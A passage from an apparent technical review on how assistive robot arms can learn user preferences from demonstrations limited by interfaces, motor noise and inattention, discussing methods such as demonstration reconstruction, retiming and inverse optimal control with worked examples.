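For someone teaching their own wheelchair-mounted arm, a model of the interface is the easiest of these to obtain. The manufacturer knows which command moves which joint, and can rule out motions that no sequence of commands would produce. But the model describes only the device, and people can differ greatly in what they manage to do with it, as the two sip-and-puff users with spinal cord injuries did. Pooling recordings could help with those differences if the people want the same thing, which Sagheb and Losey list as one of the conditions for their own method.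 That condition is reasonable when the task is stacking parts in a factory, but less so when it is serving coffee the way a particular person likes it.

Jonnavittula and Losey estimate what a person can do from the same demonstrations that the estimate is meant to interpret, which is circular when there is only one user. The choice set they generate depends only on the recordings, the device model and the chosen settings. If one person tilts the cup because they can't help it and another makes an identical recording on purpose, the algorithm gives both the same choice set and infers the same reward. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside these recordings, such as how each person performs on a task with a known goal.

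## Can a robot remove the interface's limits from what it learns?

So far, a model of the interface has only helped to decide which alternatives belong in the choice set. A designer can also use one to edit the demonstration, replacing the person's path with one they might have steered on a better device. Barsoum and colleagues (2026) do this for joystick and sip-and-puff interfaces.

### The same path from two devices

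Suppose a user moves a cup one metre along y and then one metre along x. On the joystick, both directions belong to the same control mode, so the user could have moved diagonally. The algorithm therefore treats the corner as intended and keeps it. On the sip-and-puff, the user can't move diagonally, so the algorithm attributes the corner to the device and replaces the path with a diagonal.

It works in three steps:

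1. Cut the recording wherever the user switched modes. Discard modes that the user only passed through on the way to another one, and any piece shorter than about a second, which probably came from selecting a mode by accident.
2. Compare neighbouring pieces. Keep them separate if the gripper opens or closes during either one, or if the arm comes within a set distance of an obstacle.
3. Merge the remaining pairs. Stretch the shorter piece in time until it lasts as long as the longer one, then play both at once. Repeat until no pair can merge.

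The joystick path stays the same because both its parts lie in one piece, and the algorithm never combines motions within a piece. If each leg takes 10 seconds on the sip-and-puff, the merged motion takes 10 seconds instead of 20 and covers 1.41 metres instead of 2. After several rounds of merging, the arm may move in all six degrees of freedom at once.

One of the researchers recorded demonstrations of six household tasks, including pouring cereal, cutting tofu and brushing hair. The team compared the reconstruction with a standard smoothing filter, which rounds off corners without using any information about the device. The table shows the average change from the original recordings.

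| | Joystick | Sip-and-puff |
|---|---|---|
| Time after reconstruction | −26% | −33% |
| Path length after reconstruction | −12% | −24% |
| Time after smoothing | 0% | 0% |
| Path length after smoothing | −0.5% | −3% |

These savings are in the edited demonstrations. On the main robot arm, policies trained on the original recordings completed all six tasks, while policies trained on the reconstructions completed only three. In two of the failed tasks, turning over a cup and pouring cereal, the arm reached the limits of its joints. In the third, the policies were not precise enough to put a pen in a narrow pipe. On a second arm, whose joints turn much further, both kinds of policy completed all three tasks the team tried, including putting the pen in the pipe.

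Unlike an original recording, a reconstructed path does not prove that the arm can perform the motion. Barsoum and colleagues say that their algorithm does not yet account for the robot's dynamics.

### What merging throws away

They also acknowledge that the algorithm erases a preference that coincides with the interface's limit. A sip-and-puff user may want the cup to move along y first, perhaps to keep it away from a laptop, but the algorithm will still replace the corner with a diagonal.

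The likelihood formula shows how much this assumes. Suppose there are three routes: the diagonal, y first, and x first. Under a reward called "direct", each route scores minus its length in metres. Under a reward called "y first", the y-first route scores 0 and the other two score −0.59, the same gap as between the diagonal and a corner route under "direct". The two rewards have equal priors, and β is 5.

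| What the robot receives | Routes it compares | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| y first, from a joystick | all three | 95% "y first" |
| y first, from a sip-and-puff | the two corner routes | 66% "y first" |
| the reconstructed diagonal | all three | 95% "direct" |

The joystick user could have moved diagonally but didn't, which is strong evidence for "y first". The sip-and-puff user couldn't move diagonally but did choose one corner route over the other, so the recording still slightly favours "y first". If this user goes the same way three times, the robot's confidence in "y first" should rise to 87%. Merging erases this choice, because both corner routes produce the same diagonal.

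The user may have moved along y first for a trivial reason, such as the device starting in the y mode. But knowing that they could not move diagonally only removes the evidence against a diagonal path. The evidence for one comes here from the assumption that people want short, quick motions.

Merging can also spoil a task. Suppose a user carries a cup of coffee to a flask and then tips it. Carrying and tipping use different modes on both devices, so by the rules above the robot would merge them and tip the cup on the way, unless the arm came close to an obstacle during one of the two motions. Barsoum and colleagues let the designer prevent this by adding constraints for each task. But the designer then has to know that the coffee should stay in the cup until it reaches the flask, which is the kind of thing a reward learner is supposed to learn. The cereal task could have tested for this problem,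 but the policies trained on reconstructions reached the joint limits before they finished pouring.

The obstacle check has a similar gap, because it uses distances measured along the path the user steered. If a glass stands in the middle of the table and the user goes round it with half a metre to spare, both legs may pass the check and be merged into a diagonal that runs straight through the glass.

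### Letting the robot look for a better route

A robot can infer the person's goal from the recordings, instead of editing them, and then practise reaching that goal in its own way. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, call the general problem learning from constrained demonstrations. In each state s, the robot can choose from a set of actions A, while the person can choose only from a smaller set Aᵉ(s) within A. The robot doesn't need to know which actions are in the smaller set, but it assumes that the person reaches the right goal and does so as well as their restricted actions allow.

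Since the person's actions reflect the restriction, the method ignores them and scores states by how close they are to the goal. A state that came k steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value δᵏ, where δ is a number slightly below 1. With δ at 0.95, the goal is worth 1, a state ten steps earlier 0.60 and a state 40 steps earlier 0.13. The reward for each step is the change in value:

reward = f(next state) − f(current state)

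where f is a neural network that estimates these values. An earlier version of this idea pushed the value of the states the robot explored towards zero unless they resembled the demonstrations. That discourages shortcuts, because the robot loses reward as soon as it leaves the demonstrated path.

Li and colleagues therefore add an estimate of confidence by running the network several times with random parts of it switched off. If a state's estimated value barely changes between runs, they treat it as reliable. When the robot's own attempt passes from one state with a reliable value to another, the method fills in the values of the states between them. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 40 steps before the goal and rejoins it six steps later, at a point ten steps before the goal. The method treats the state halfway along this shortcut as 25 steps from the goal and gives it a value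 of 0.28 instead of zero.

Early in training the robot moves at random, so the time between two states is a poor measure of progress. The method therefore introduces the filled-in values gradually. Without this precaution, the robot failed to learn a simulated picking task.

The simplest test used a grid with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite corner. A program that could move only up, down, left and right gave a single demonstration, along the top row and down the right-hand column. The robot could also move diagonally. The new method found the diagonal shortcut, while the others kept to the demonstrated route.

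The restriction explains why the demonstrator did not move diagonally, but not why it followed the edge. On an open grid of six squares by six, 252 routes are equally short without diagonal moves, and some of them zigzag close to the diagonal. A person who went round the edge might have wanted to keep the middle clear. This demonstrator was a search program with no such preference, so the shortcut was harmless.

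In a simulated maze, Li and colleagues limited the demonstrator's acceleration to a tenth of the robot's. Their method reached the goal every time, always using accelerations outside the demonstrator's range. Copying the demonstrated actions succeeded in 12% of attempts. Imitating the demonstrated sequence of states succeeded in 51%, even though that method also used only accelerations outside the demonstrator's range, so stronger actions alone were not enough. The closest competitor was an earlier progress-based method, which took 113 steps on average, compared with 100 for theirs.

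Self-supervised reward regression, the refinement of D-REX, failed to learn a successful policy from restricted demonstrations in the picking task. But part of the new method's advantage may come from better exploration, because it also beat the other methods in a simulated pushing task where the robot and demonstrator had the same range of actions.

People demonstrated picking up a cube by using a game controller that moved a simulated arm along one axis at a time. The robot practised in simulation before the team transferred its policy to a real arm, which completed the task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 for a policy that copied the demonstrations. That is about eight times as fast, although the paper says ten. The abstract of the conference version, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026), gives 11 seconds and still says ten times.

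This method and the reconstruction change how the robot gets to the end of a demonstration, but not where the demonstration ends. The coffee user's recordings end with a tilted, partly empty cup. A robot that measures progress towards that state will learn to reach it sooner.

### Slowness that comes from the controls

Interfaces also slow people down, and a policy that imitates slow recordings will be slow too. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that even operators with more than 100 hours of experience struggled to steer robot arms as fluently as they used their own hands. It attributes this to a partly blocked view, the lack of touch, differences between the robot's body and the operator's, and delays in the equipment.

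DemoSpeedup speeds up the recordings before training the final policy. It first trains a policy on the recordings at their original speed and samples many actions from it at each moment. Close agreement among the samples is treated as a sign that the task needs precision, so the method limits the speedup there. It speeds up the recording more where the samples vary, on the assumption that the operator was moving casually.

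In 11 simulated tasks, the resulting policies were about twice as fast on average and at most three times as fast. For one of the two types of policy tested, the average success rate rose from 77% to 82%. On a real two-armed robot, the same type sorted bottles in 20 seconds instead of 57 and succeeded in 31 of 40 trials instead of 29. When the team doubled the speed of a conveyor belt, the original policy succeeded in 2 of 30 trials and the accelerated one in 16.

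Variation is an imperfect sign that speed doesn't matter. Someone might carry a full cup by a different route each time, but always slowly. DemoSpeedup could then classify this part of the task as casual and speed it up. Guo and colleagues also have to choose the acceleration rates by hand, because some operators leave more room for improvement than others.

*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recordings at their original speed and accelerates the robot when it acts, slowing it down for grasps and intricate motions. It reports speeds of up to 4 times the demonstrations in simulation and 3.2 times on real robots. The 3.2 figure comes from wiping a board, where the system succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, while a policy that simply ran faster succeeded in 9.

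In most of the other real tasks, SAIL was more reliable than simply speeding up the policy, but not always reliable enough to be useful. It stacked cups in 4 of 10 trials and folded cloth in 3 of 10, while the sped-up policy succeeded once at each. In one simulated task, the extra momentum could make the robot throw a can out of the workspace.

Both systems use the slow demonstrations themselves to determine where to accelerate. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead learn the pace from people who moved faster. They train a model on remotely operated demonstrations and on demonstrations in which people moved a handheld gripper. Given a path, the camera images along it and the instruction, the model predicts how fast people with a handheld gripper would follow each part. The method then keeps the slow demonstration's path and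 uses these predictions to replace its timing.

This comparison helps show where remote control slows operators down. On remotely operated paths, the model speeds up the arm by 1.57 times near grasps and releases, but only 1.28 times in between. DemoSpeedup and SAIL generally do the reverse, because they treat grasps as needing care. Moon and colleagues attribute the difference to remote operators slowing down more around grasps than people holding the gripper do. So some of what looks like care is probably hesitation caused by the controls.

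In 120 simulated tasks, policies trained on the retimed demonstrations succeeded an average of 4.9 percentage points more often than ordinary policies accelerated uniformly to the same speed. A real arm stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02, and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at each speed. The cup demonstrations were recorded with a handheld gripper, so the gain did not come from removing the effects of remote control. The team had retimed all the recordings to match the pace of the shortest quarter of them. A policy trained only on that quarter succeeded in 9 of 30 trials.

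Moon and colleagues note that their model cannot produce a pace that no demonstrator has shown. This restriction is useful when nobody knows how fast the robot should go, because at least some people have moved at the speeds the model suggests. But they may not be the people the robot will serve.

Fluent demonstrations may also be harder to learn from. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report 50.0% success for policies trained on fluent demonstrations and 64.4% for policies trained on what they call deliberate ones.

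### What the person may have meant

Sagheb and Losey's counterfactual behaviour cloning, which copies what a person may have meant, needs no model of the device. The actions it considers can include one that the person intended but could not command, which a choice set has to leave out.

For every recorded action a, the possible meanings are the actions a′ with ‖a − a′‖ ≤ Δ, where the designer chooses the radius Δ. If the designer scales the actions so that the largest has size 1, Sagheb and Losey recommend a radius between 0.2 and 0.5. The robot then looks for the policy π that minimises:

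−Σ π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s), summed over the recorded states and the actions within each radius

Here π(a′ | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a′ in state s, and π̂ is the same probability rescaled to add up to one within the radius. The sum is smallest when the policy puts all its probability on a single action inside the radius, no matter which one. Neural networks also tend to produce similar outputs in similar states, so the robot learns actions that stay close to the recordings but vary less.

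Treating each action as a set of possible meanings works well for scattered errors. Suppose a driver wants to go straight but steers 0.2 to the left at one moment and 0.2 to the right at the next. If each set has a radius of 0.4, the two sets overlap, and the overlap includes straight ahead. The robot can choose one action from the overlap instead of copying the errors.

Now suppose the joystick always pulls 0.2 to the left. Every set still includes straight ahead, but it also includes 0.2 to the left, which explains all the recordings consistently, so the formula does not favor going straight.

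The coffee user has the same problem. If an action of size 1 means a tilt of 90 degrees, the largest recommended radius covers 45 degrees. The user demonstrated a tilt of 60 degrees, so an upright cup lies outside the set. A larger radius would include it, but would not make the robot prefer it to the 60-degree tilt.

Sagheb and Losey tested the method with 20 students, who steered a car through an intersection, balanced a pole on a cart and drove round a race track in simulation. The students also each used a joystick to make a real robot arm play air hockey for two minutes. Sagheb and Losey trained the robot on samples equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of the pooled hockey data, repeating the training 50 times for each method. The robot hit the puck more often with the new method than with the three alternatives (p < 0.001), and it needed less time per hit.

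Some of the participants' errors may have been consistently in one direction, but the experiment did not separate these from random errors. In the tests with simulated demonstrators, the team controlled the errors and centred them all on zero. The results therefore support using the method for random errors, such as those from unsteady hands, but its effect on errors in a consistent direction remains untested.

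### Does the person want the faster, more direct motion?

Reconstruction, practice towards a goal and retiming all rely on the assumption that people would move faster or more directly if they could. In the method of Li and colleagues, the designer, rather than the demonstrations, supplies this preference by making later rewards count for less, so that quicker routes earn more. Without that discount, all routes from a given start to the goal would earn the same total, because the rewards along a route add up to the value of the last state minus the value of the first.

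That choice is reasonable for a conveyor belt but more doubtful for brushing hair, where the reconstruction by Barsoum and colleagues shortened the sip-and-puff demonstration from 16.3 seconds to 11.7. The person whose hair is being brushed may want the brush to move slowly. The paper describes the reconstructed paths as respecting user preferences, but the only demonstrator was one of the researchers, and the team leaves asking the intended users for a later study.

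A more serious difficulty is that a limit on the demonstrator's actions can itself express a preference. Li and colleagues call the limits in their simulated experiments realistic because people often collect demonstrations at restricted speeds for safety and reliability. A carer who limits an arm's speed near someone's face wants the arm to move slowly there, even though the limit also prevents the demonstrator from moving faster. In the maze experiment, every action of the successful policy was outside the demonstrator's range. If that range had been a safety rule, the robot would have mistaken a preference for an inability, the reverse of the coffee robot's error, and broken the rule at every step.

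A designer can avoid this by recording why each limit exists. Barsoum and colleagues distinguish between limits that come from the task, the surroundings and the interface, and remove only the interface's limits. The set Aᵉ(s) doesn't make this distinction, but Li and colleagues note that their method also works when the robot's own actions are restricted, as long as it can still do everything the demonstrator could. The designer can therefore apply a safety limit to both the demonstrator and the robot, and remove only the interface's limits.

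When nobody has recorded the reasons, the speeds in the demonstrations give some indication. Suppose a device allows up to 10 centimetres per second. If a user always moves at 10, the device may be limiting them. If they usually move at 5, they have passed up a faster motion that the device allowed, much as the joystick user passed up the diagonal. But the experienced operators that Guo and colleagues describe were slow because remote control is difficult. A user who stays at 5 may also be unable to go faster without losing control of the arm.

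## How can motor limits be separated from preferences?

The body rarely limits movement as sharply as a sip-and-puff device, which either can or cannot move a cup diagonally. Someone who moves an arm slowly to keep control of it could usually go faster, but would make more mistakes. The signals that drive the muscles vary at random, and this variation, called signal-dependent noise, grows in proportion to the signal, so forceful movements are less accurate than gentle ones. Similarly, the larger a stimulus is, the less precisely people sense its size, which is known as Weber's law. Muscles also respond late. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) represents this lag with two filters between the nerve signal and the force on the hand, each with a time constant of 40 milliseconds.

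A person therefore can't choose an exact trajectory, only a way of steering, such as how hard to push and how strongly to correct an error. *Embodied sensorimotor control* points out that a hand can reach a cup of coffee along infinitely many paths, yet people's movements are remarkably alike. Optimal feedback control, a theory Todorov and Jordan proposed in 2002, explains this by assuming that people steer in the way that minimises their expected cost, given the noise in their muscles and senses. It predicts, for example, that they correct an error only if it threatens the goal.

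### Three reasons for a slow reach

As a simplified example, suppose someone moves a hand 50 centimetres to a target in T seconds. The scatter of the endpoint is k times the speed, because faster movements need stronger commands. The expected cost is:

cost = (a k² + e) × speed² + T

Here a is the penalty for missing, e is the penalty for effort, and each second subtracts one point. For an ordinary person with a = 400, k = 0.05 and e = 1, the best duration is 1 second, with a scatter of 2.5 centimetres.

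The best duration depends only on the sum a k² + e. Multiplying any one of a, k² or e by 15 changes that sum by the same amount and doubles the best duration. The last column gives the best duration when the target is a wide tray that nobody can miss.

| Why the person is slow | Duration | Scatter | Duration with the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort costs 15 times as much | 2 s | 1.25 cm | 1.96 s |
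| Missing costs 15 times as much | 2 s | 1.25 cm | 0.79 s |
| Noise has 15 times the variance | 2 s | 4.8 cm | 0.79 s |

The scatter identifies the person with noisy muscles. The other two match in both duration and scatter, so only their responses to the tray distinguish them. The careful person speeds up, while the person who dislikes effort hardly does.

How long a robot should take depends on which explanation is right, because it should adopt the person's penalty for missing but not their effort or noise. If the robot has a fifth of the ordinary noise and no penalty for effort, it should take 0.67 seconds for the careful person and 0.27 seconds for either of the others, rather than copying the 2 seconds.

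### Working back from movements to costs

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, infer such costs from recorded movements. Their model of a reach has this cost:

(final position − target)² + (v × final velocity)² + (f × final force)² + r × average squared command

The first term has a weight of 1, so v, f and r measure how much the person cares about stopping, relaxing and saving effort compared with hitting the target. The method infers these three numbers and treats the arm's mechanics and the noise in the muscles and senses as known, because movement researchers often have good models of these and know least about the person's preferences.

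The person acts on an estimate of where their hand is and how it is moving, which combines a prediction with noisy sensations. An observer can record the hand but not this estimate. The method therefore keeps a probability distribution over what the person believes and updates it as the hand moves:

1. For one candidate set of costs, compute the best way to steer and the best way to combine predictions with sensations.
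2. Use the current distribution over the person's belief to predict where the hand will go next.
3. Compare the prediction with the recording. This gives the likelihood of that step and also revises the distribution over the belief.
4. Multiply the likelihoods of all the steps, and search for the costs that make the product largest.

Signal-dependent noise complicates the second step because it multiplies one uncertain quantity by another, and the result no longer follows a normal distribution. Schultheis and colleagues approximate the result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

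The method needs neither an assumed choice set nor β. If the person's body makes a movement very unlikely, the model gives that movement a very low probability, whatever the person wants. Motor noise also accounts for differences between attempts, which a Boltzmann-rational model would attribute to unreliable choices. The method still assumes that people steer about as well as their motor noise allows.

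In simulated reaches, where the true costs were known, the average error was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. When the team left signal-dependent noise out of the model, the error rose to 1.766. If these are natural logarithms, the first error is about 3% and the second is nearly a factor of six. With constant noise set to the true average level, which an experimenter would not normally know, the error was still 0.702, or about a factor of two. A learner that knows how noisy a person's movements are on average, but not how the noise depends on force, can therefore still get the person's costs badly wrong.

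In these tests, the observer had the full state of the arm. When it had only the hand's position, the errors for v and f rose to 0.11 and 0.26, although the inferred costs still produced nearly the same movements. Different preferences about how to stop can evidently produce almost the same hand positions.

The only real reaches in the study came from a rhesus monkey rewarded for moving its hand to a target and holding it there. Simulations with the inferred costs looked convincingly like the recordings. But the monkey's true costs were unknown, and the simulated tests had shown that inferred costs can be wrong even when they reproduce a movement.

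### What if the noise is unknown too?

For a new user with a tremor, the noise may be as uncertain as the preferences. Karg and colleagues infer the noise and the preferences together. They also prove that signal-dependent noise changes the average movement as well as its spread, because the best response to it is to use gentler commands. If the noise were constant, the average movement in their linear model would depend only on the costs. When a learner averages a user's recordings to remove signal-dependent noise, the average will therefore still reflect the gentler commands, and the learner may mistake them for a preference.

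The test simulated a hand as a one-kilogram point moving in two dimensions. The algorithm recovered the strength of the signal-dependent motor noise to within 3%. The inferred model also reproduced the average movement almost perfectly, and the spread nearly as well. But relative to the penalty for missing in one direction, the effort weights were off by 41%, the force weights by 64%, and the two velocity weights by 98% and 394%. The sensory noise estimates were even worse, and one was nearly 700 times too large.

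More recordings would not have reduced these errors, because the algorithm already had the exact mean and variance of the simulated movements. A more thorough search might have helped, but the search had already taken almost 20 hours. The test suggests that motor noise is comparatively easy to measure from the scatter in movements, while several sets of costs can fit the same reach.

### A detour to see better

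Both methods assume linear mechanics, but an arm's joints make its mechanics nonlinear. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach by treating the mechanics as approximately linear near the recorded movement. It infers the penalties for effort and for arriving too fast together with the motor and sensory noise.

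They tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 100 sets of true values for each task and 50 movements for each set. In reaching with a two-jointed arm, the median error was 11%, compared with 93% for an older method based on maximum causal entropy. In walking to a target, the errors were 31% and 199%. Part of this gap arises because the older method does not model uncertain perception, and the comparison includes its estimates of noise as well as costs.

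In another simulation, a walker has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side, and it senses its own position less accurately the further it is from the light. It first goes towards the light, away from the target, and then turns back. An observer could conclude that the walker likes the light or that it wanted to see where it was. The walker had no liking for the light, and the new method correctly attributed the detour to poor perception, while the older one inferred a desire to be on the lit side. A robot that learned this mistaken preference would take the same detour even if it could sense its position perfectly in the dark.

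The paper's title claims that the method "disentangles perceptual uncertainty and behavioral costs", but a larger test in the appendix supports only part of this. Across 100 sets of true values, the method estimated perceptual uncertainty fairly accurately, while the older method failed completely. But the new method's estimates of the target position were more variable, and it estimated the liking for the light only about as well as the older method. One likely reason is that a walker who needs the light to see goes there anyway, so liking it barely changes the path.

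### Expecting a near target or disliking a long throw

People also act on expectations. Someone who throws a bean bag too short may mind overshooting more than undershooting, perhaps because there is a window behind the target. Or they may see the target poorly and guess that it is nearer than it is, because most earlier targets were nearer. A robot should adopt the person's caution in the first case but correct their mistake in the second.

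Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, infer expectations, costs and noise from single actions such as throws. For each candidate explanation, their method must work out the best action for a person who sees and moves imprecisely, which is normally slow. They therefore train a neural network in advance to give the best action for a wide range of expectations, costs and noise levels. The method is "amortised" because it does the slow computation once and reuses the result. Training takes 10 minutes, and analysing 60 throws then takes about 10 seconds. The method gives a range of plausible explanations rather than a single best one, which shows when two causes are hard to tell apart.

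For one type of cost, they derive a formula that explains the problem. If the person gives weight β to accuracy and 1 − β to saving effort (a different β from the rationality parameter), they aim for this distance:

aim = β × μ₀^w × (terms that contain neither β nor μ₀)

Here μ₀ is the distance the person typically expects, and w is the influence of that expectation, which grows as vision gets worse. Since β and μ₀ appear only in this product, a lower β and a lower μ₀ can have exactly the same effect.

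Suppose one person has β = 0.9 and expects targets at 1.5 metres, while another doesn't mind effort (β = 1) and expects them at 1.215 metres. If poor visibility makes w equal to 0.5, the two aim for the same distance at every target, so we can't tell them apart however many throws we observe. If the target becomes clearer and w falls to 0.2, the second person aims 6.5% further than the first.

Straub and colleagues tested this remedy in simulation, using the first person's values. With 45 throws at each of two levels of visibility, the program estimated both effort and expectation well. With 90 throws at a single level, both estimates were less certain. The remedy assumes that changing the visibility doesn't change what people want or expect. The researcher also has to know how poorly the person sees, which Straub and colleagues suggest measuring separately. *Identifiability of Bayesian models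 of perception* analyses more generally when behaviour reveals a person's expectations, perception and costs.

They also applied the program to existing data on people throwing bean bags, sliding a virtual puck and producing a set force, and compared seven types of cost. They show results for one example person from each task. The thrower's apparent expectation was close to the true average distance of 2.15 metres, and a cost that treats overshooting and undershooting differently fitted slightly better than the rest. For the puck, the researchers could not distinguish between the costs using the data. In the force task, the person's inferred expectation depended heavily on which cost the researchers assumed.

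A good fit alone is weak evidence for a particular combination of expectations and costs. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* cites a theorem that every admissible decision rule is optimal under at least one such combination. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some.

### Modelling the body or shrinking the choice set

An explicit model of effort can predict how behaviour will change when the device does, which a list of reachable trajectories does not. Suppose the coffee cup tips to 90 degrees unless the user corrects it, and the user steadily holds it at 60. One explanation is that they can't push the joystick any further. Another is that they could, but pushing is tiring, so they minimise tilt² + 2 × push², where one unit of push corrects one degree. Or they may simply want 60 degrees. The designer now makes the joystick three times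 as sensitive:

| Explanation | Tilt before | Tilt after |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot push further | 60° | 0° |
| Finds pushing tiring | 60° | 16° |
| Wants 60 degrees | 60° | 60° |

The robot should carry the cup upright in the first two cases, so it doesn't need to know which one applies. A choice set of 60 and 90 degrees describes only the old joystick, and the designer would need to define another for the new device. But the models of Schultheis and colleagues and of Karg and colleagues set no maximum command, so they could represent the first user only approximately, as someone who finds pushing tiring. Removing the unreachable trajectories is a more accurate way to represent a hard limit like this one.

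The accuracy of the predictions depends on the model of the body. For example, *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* measures how the duration of people's wrist movements grows with distance, infers from this how much they mind taking time, and then predicts how they move in pairs. The calculation uses an average figure for the inertia of the hand and the robot it holds. That is reasonable for a group of typical participants, but an average may be very inaccurate for someone with stiff or weak muscles.

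People can also be wrong about their own bodies. *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight* reports evidence that people in microgravity underestimate their body mass. Someone who thinks their arm is lighter than it is will push too gently at first, and a learner that assumes people know their own mass could mistake the gentle push for a dislike of effort. A user adapting to a new injury or wheelchair might misjudge their movements in a similar way.

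Recent work has made the inference faster, but which costs to consider is still an open question. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2025), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, cut the computing time for a simulated reaching task by a factor of 15 and found that their method tolerated very large amounts of noise. A wrong model of the body is a different problem from noisy data, however, and *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that methods of this kind remain highly sensitive to both. It also questions whether a single cost function can describe all human reaching.

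Most of the tests here used simulated people who obeyed the same type of model that the learner assumed. Jonnavittula and Losey gave a robot their smaller choice sets and measured whether it served the person better. None of the studies of reaching, walking and throwing did this with the inferred costs. Schultheis and colleagues list robots that learn from imperfect demonstrators as a possible future use. For an assistive arm, a designer could first estimate the user's motor noise in a short exercise with a known goal, such as touching a marked spot at different speeds. The robot could then keep that estimate fixed while it learns how the user wants the coffee carried.

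## What if the person did not notice or understand a better option?

People sometimes pass up an available option because they didn't notice it or were wrong about what it would do. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells peanuts in an expensive, showy packet and in a cheaper, plainer one that holds more. A shopper notices only the showy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes showy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

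The shopper could have picked up the cheaper packet but didn't know it was there. Their real choice set therefore contained only the packet they bought, and the robot can learn nothing about their taste from the purchase. Suppose the robot considers two rewards, "good value" and "showy packaging", each of which puts a different packet one point ahead. If β is 5 and the priors are equal, a robot that assumes the shopper knew about both packets becomes 99% confident in "showy packaging" after one purchase.

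Like the robot that copied the coffee user's tilt, this robot will keep predicting behaviour correctly, because the packaging did influence the purchase by attracting the shopper's attention. But it will make mistakes when it shops on the shopper's behalf.

### A path the person never considered

Freedman and colleagues drew most of their simulated choice sets at random, but in one grid they gave the simulated person a plausible human bias. This person considers only paths that end at the goal, since people often use "goal" to mean the end of a task. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so it assumes the person also considered a path that ends elsewhere and avoids all the lava. The person didn't consider that path, and demonstrates a long one that crosses some lava.

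This one extra path led to a regret of 0.666, compared with a mean of 0.228 for the same class of error (B2) in the random simulations. The robot also ended up less certain than if it had known the real set, with entropy 0.614 higher. The result comes from a single grid and a bias chosen by the researchers, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But it does suggest that the wording of an instruction can stop a person from considering some options without the designer noticing.

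### Drivers who overlook ice

To correct for overlooked options, a learner needs a model of what people overlook. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, build one for driving. In their simplest task, a car moves across a grid towards a goal worth 100 points. If it hits a parked car or a wall, it loses 100 points and the trip ends. It loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 1 or 2 for each move. Ice has no penalty of its own, but a car that drives onto it has a 40% chance of slipping sideways, possibly into an obstacle.

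Before setting off, the simulated driver picks a set of objects M to keep in mind. The driver then plans the best route as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of picking a particular set is:

P(M) ∝ exp(V(M) − |M| + H(M))

V(M) is the average reward the driver would actually earn by planning with only those objects. |M| is the number of objects, which stands for the mental effort of tracking them. H(M) describes habits of attention, such as those of a driver who learned in a warm place and seldom thinks about ice.

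If the habit subtracts 10 points for each ice patch and the effort of keeping the patch in mind subtracts 1, doing so is worthwhile only when it improves the expected reward by more than 11 points. In the team's example, a driver with this bias of 10 crosses one ice patch and goes around another. A driver with a bias of 100 crosses both and risks hitting parked cars, while a driver with unlimited attention avoids both.

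Banerjee and colleagues then tested standard inverse reinforcement learning on 100 generated trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice and pay attention to cones. The standard learner assumed that the driver had noticed everything. To simplify the task, the team gave it the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars. It could fit a bonus for driving on ice and a separate bonus for ice between cones. It could also adjust its estimates of how randomly the driver acted and how much the driver cared about the future.

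Even with these invented rewards, the learner could not reproduce the behaviour. The real driver crossed two ice patches between the cones about equally often. The fitted driver mostly crossed the first and avoided the second, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This is probably because someone who enjoys ice but knows it is slippery will still avoid a patch where slipping is dangerous, while someone who hasn't noticed the ice treats both patches the same.

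A poor fit like this is useful because, unlike the peanut shopper or the coffee user's "hold at 60" reward, it shows the designer that something is wrong with the model. But the team picked this scenario to prove that rewards alone cannot always explain inattentive behaviour. In other scenarios, an invented liking for ice might fit well.

The attention model can also be used in reverse to estimate a driver's habits from their trips. The team simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and recorded 125 trips by each across 25 road layouts. The method recovered the habits for ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car has such bad consequences that most drivers in the model notice it whatever their habits, so it is hard to infer those habits from their trips.

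A second test used ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, taken from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A trained program drove one car and noticed only one other vehicle at a time, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. For 215 simulated drivers, the method recovered three habits of attention from about 12 minutes of driving each.

All the inattentive drivers in these tests were simulated, and each kept the same objects in mind for the whole trip. More importantly for reward learning, the method assumes the driver's reward is already known. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating rewards and attention together to future work.

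### Wrong ideas about the controls

A person may also notice an option but be wrong about what it does. Suppose a lever on the coffee user's arm either levels the cup or empties it, depending on which way they push. The user wants the cup level but has the directions reversed, so they push the lever the wrong way and spill the coffee. If β is 5 and the rewards for a level cup and an empty one differ by one point, a robot that assumes the user understands the lever is 99% confident that they wanted to spill the coffee.

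If the robot thinks the user is equally likely to have the directions right or reversed, its confidence drops to 50%, because a confused user who wants the cup level pushes the same way as a well-informed one who wants a spill. To tell them apart, the robot can first set a task with a known goal, such as using the same lever to level an empty cup. If the user pushes the wrong way there too, the robot learns that they probably have the directions reversed. When the user later spills the coffee, the robot can be 98.7% confident that they wanted the cup level.

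Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method. It has three steps:

1. Record the person attempting several tasks whose rewards the robot knows.
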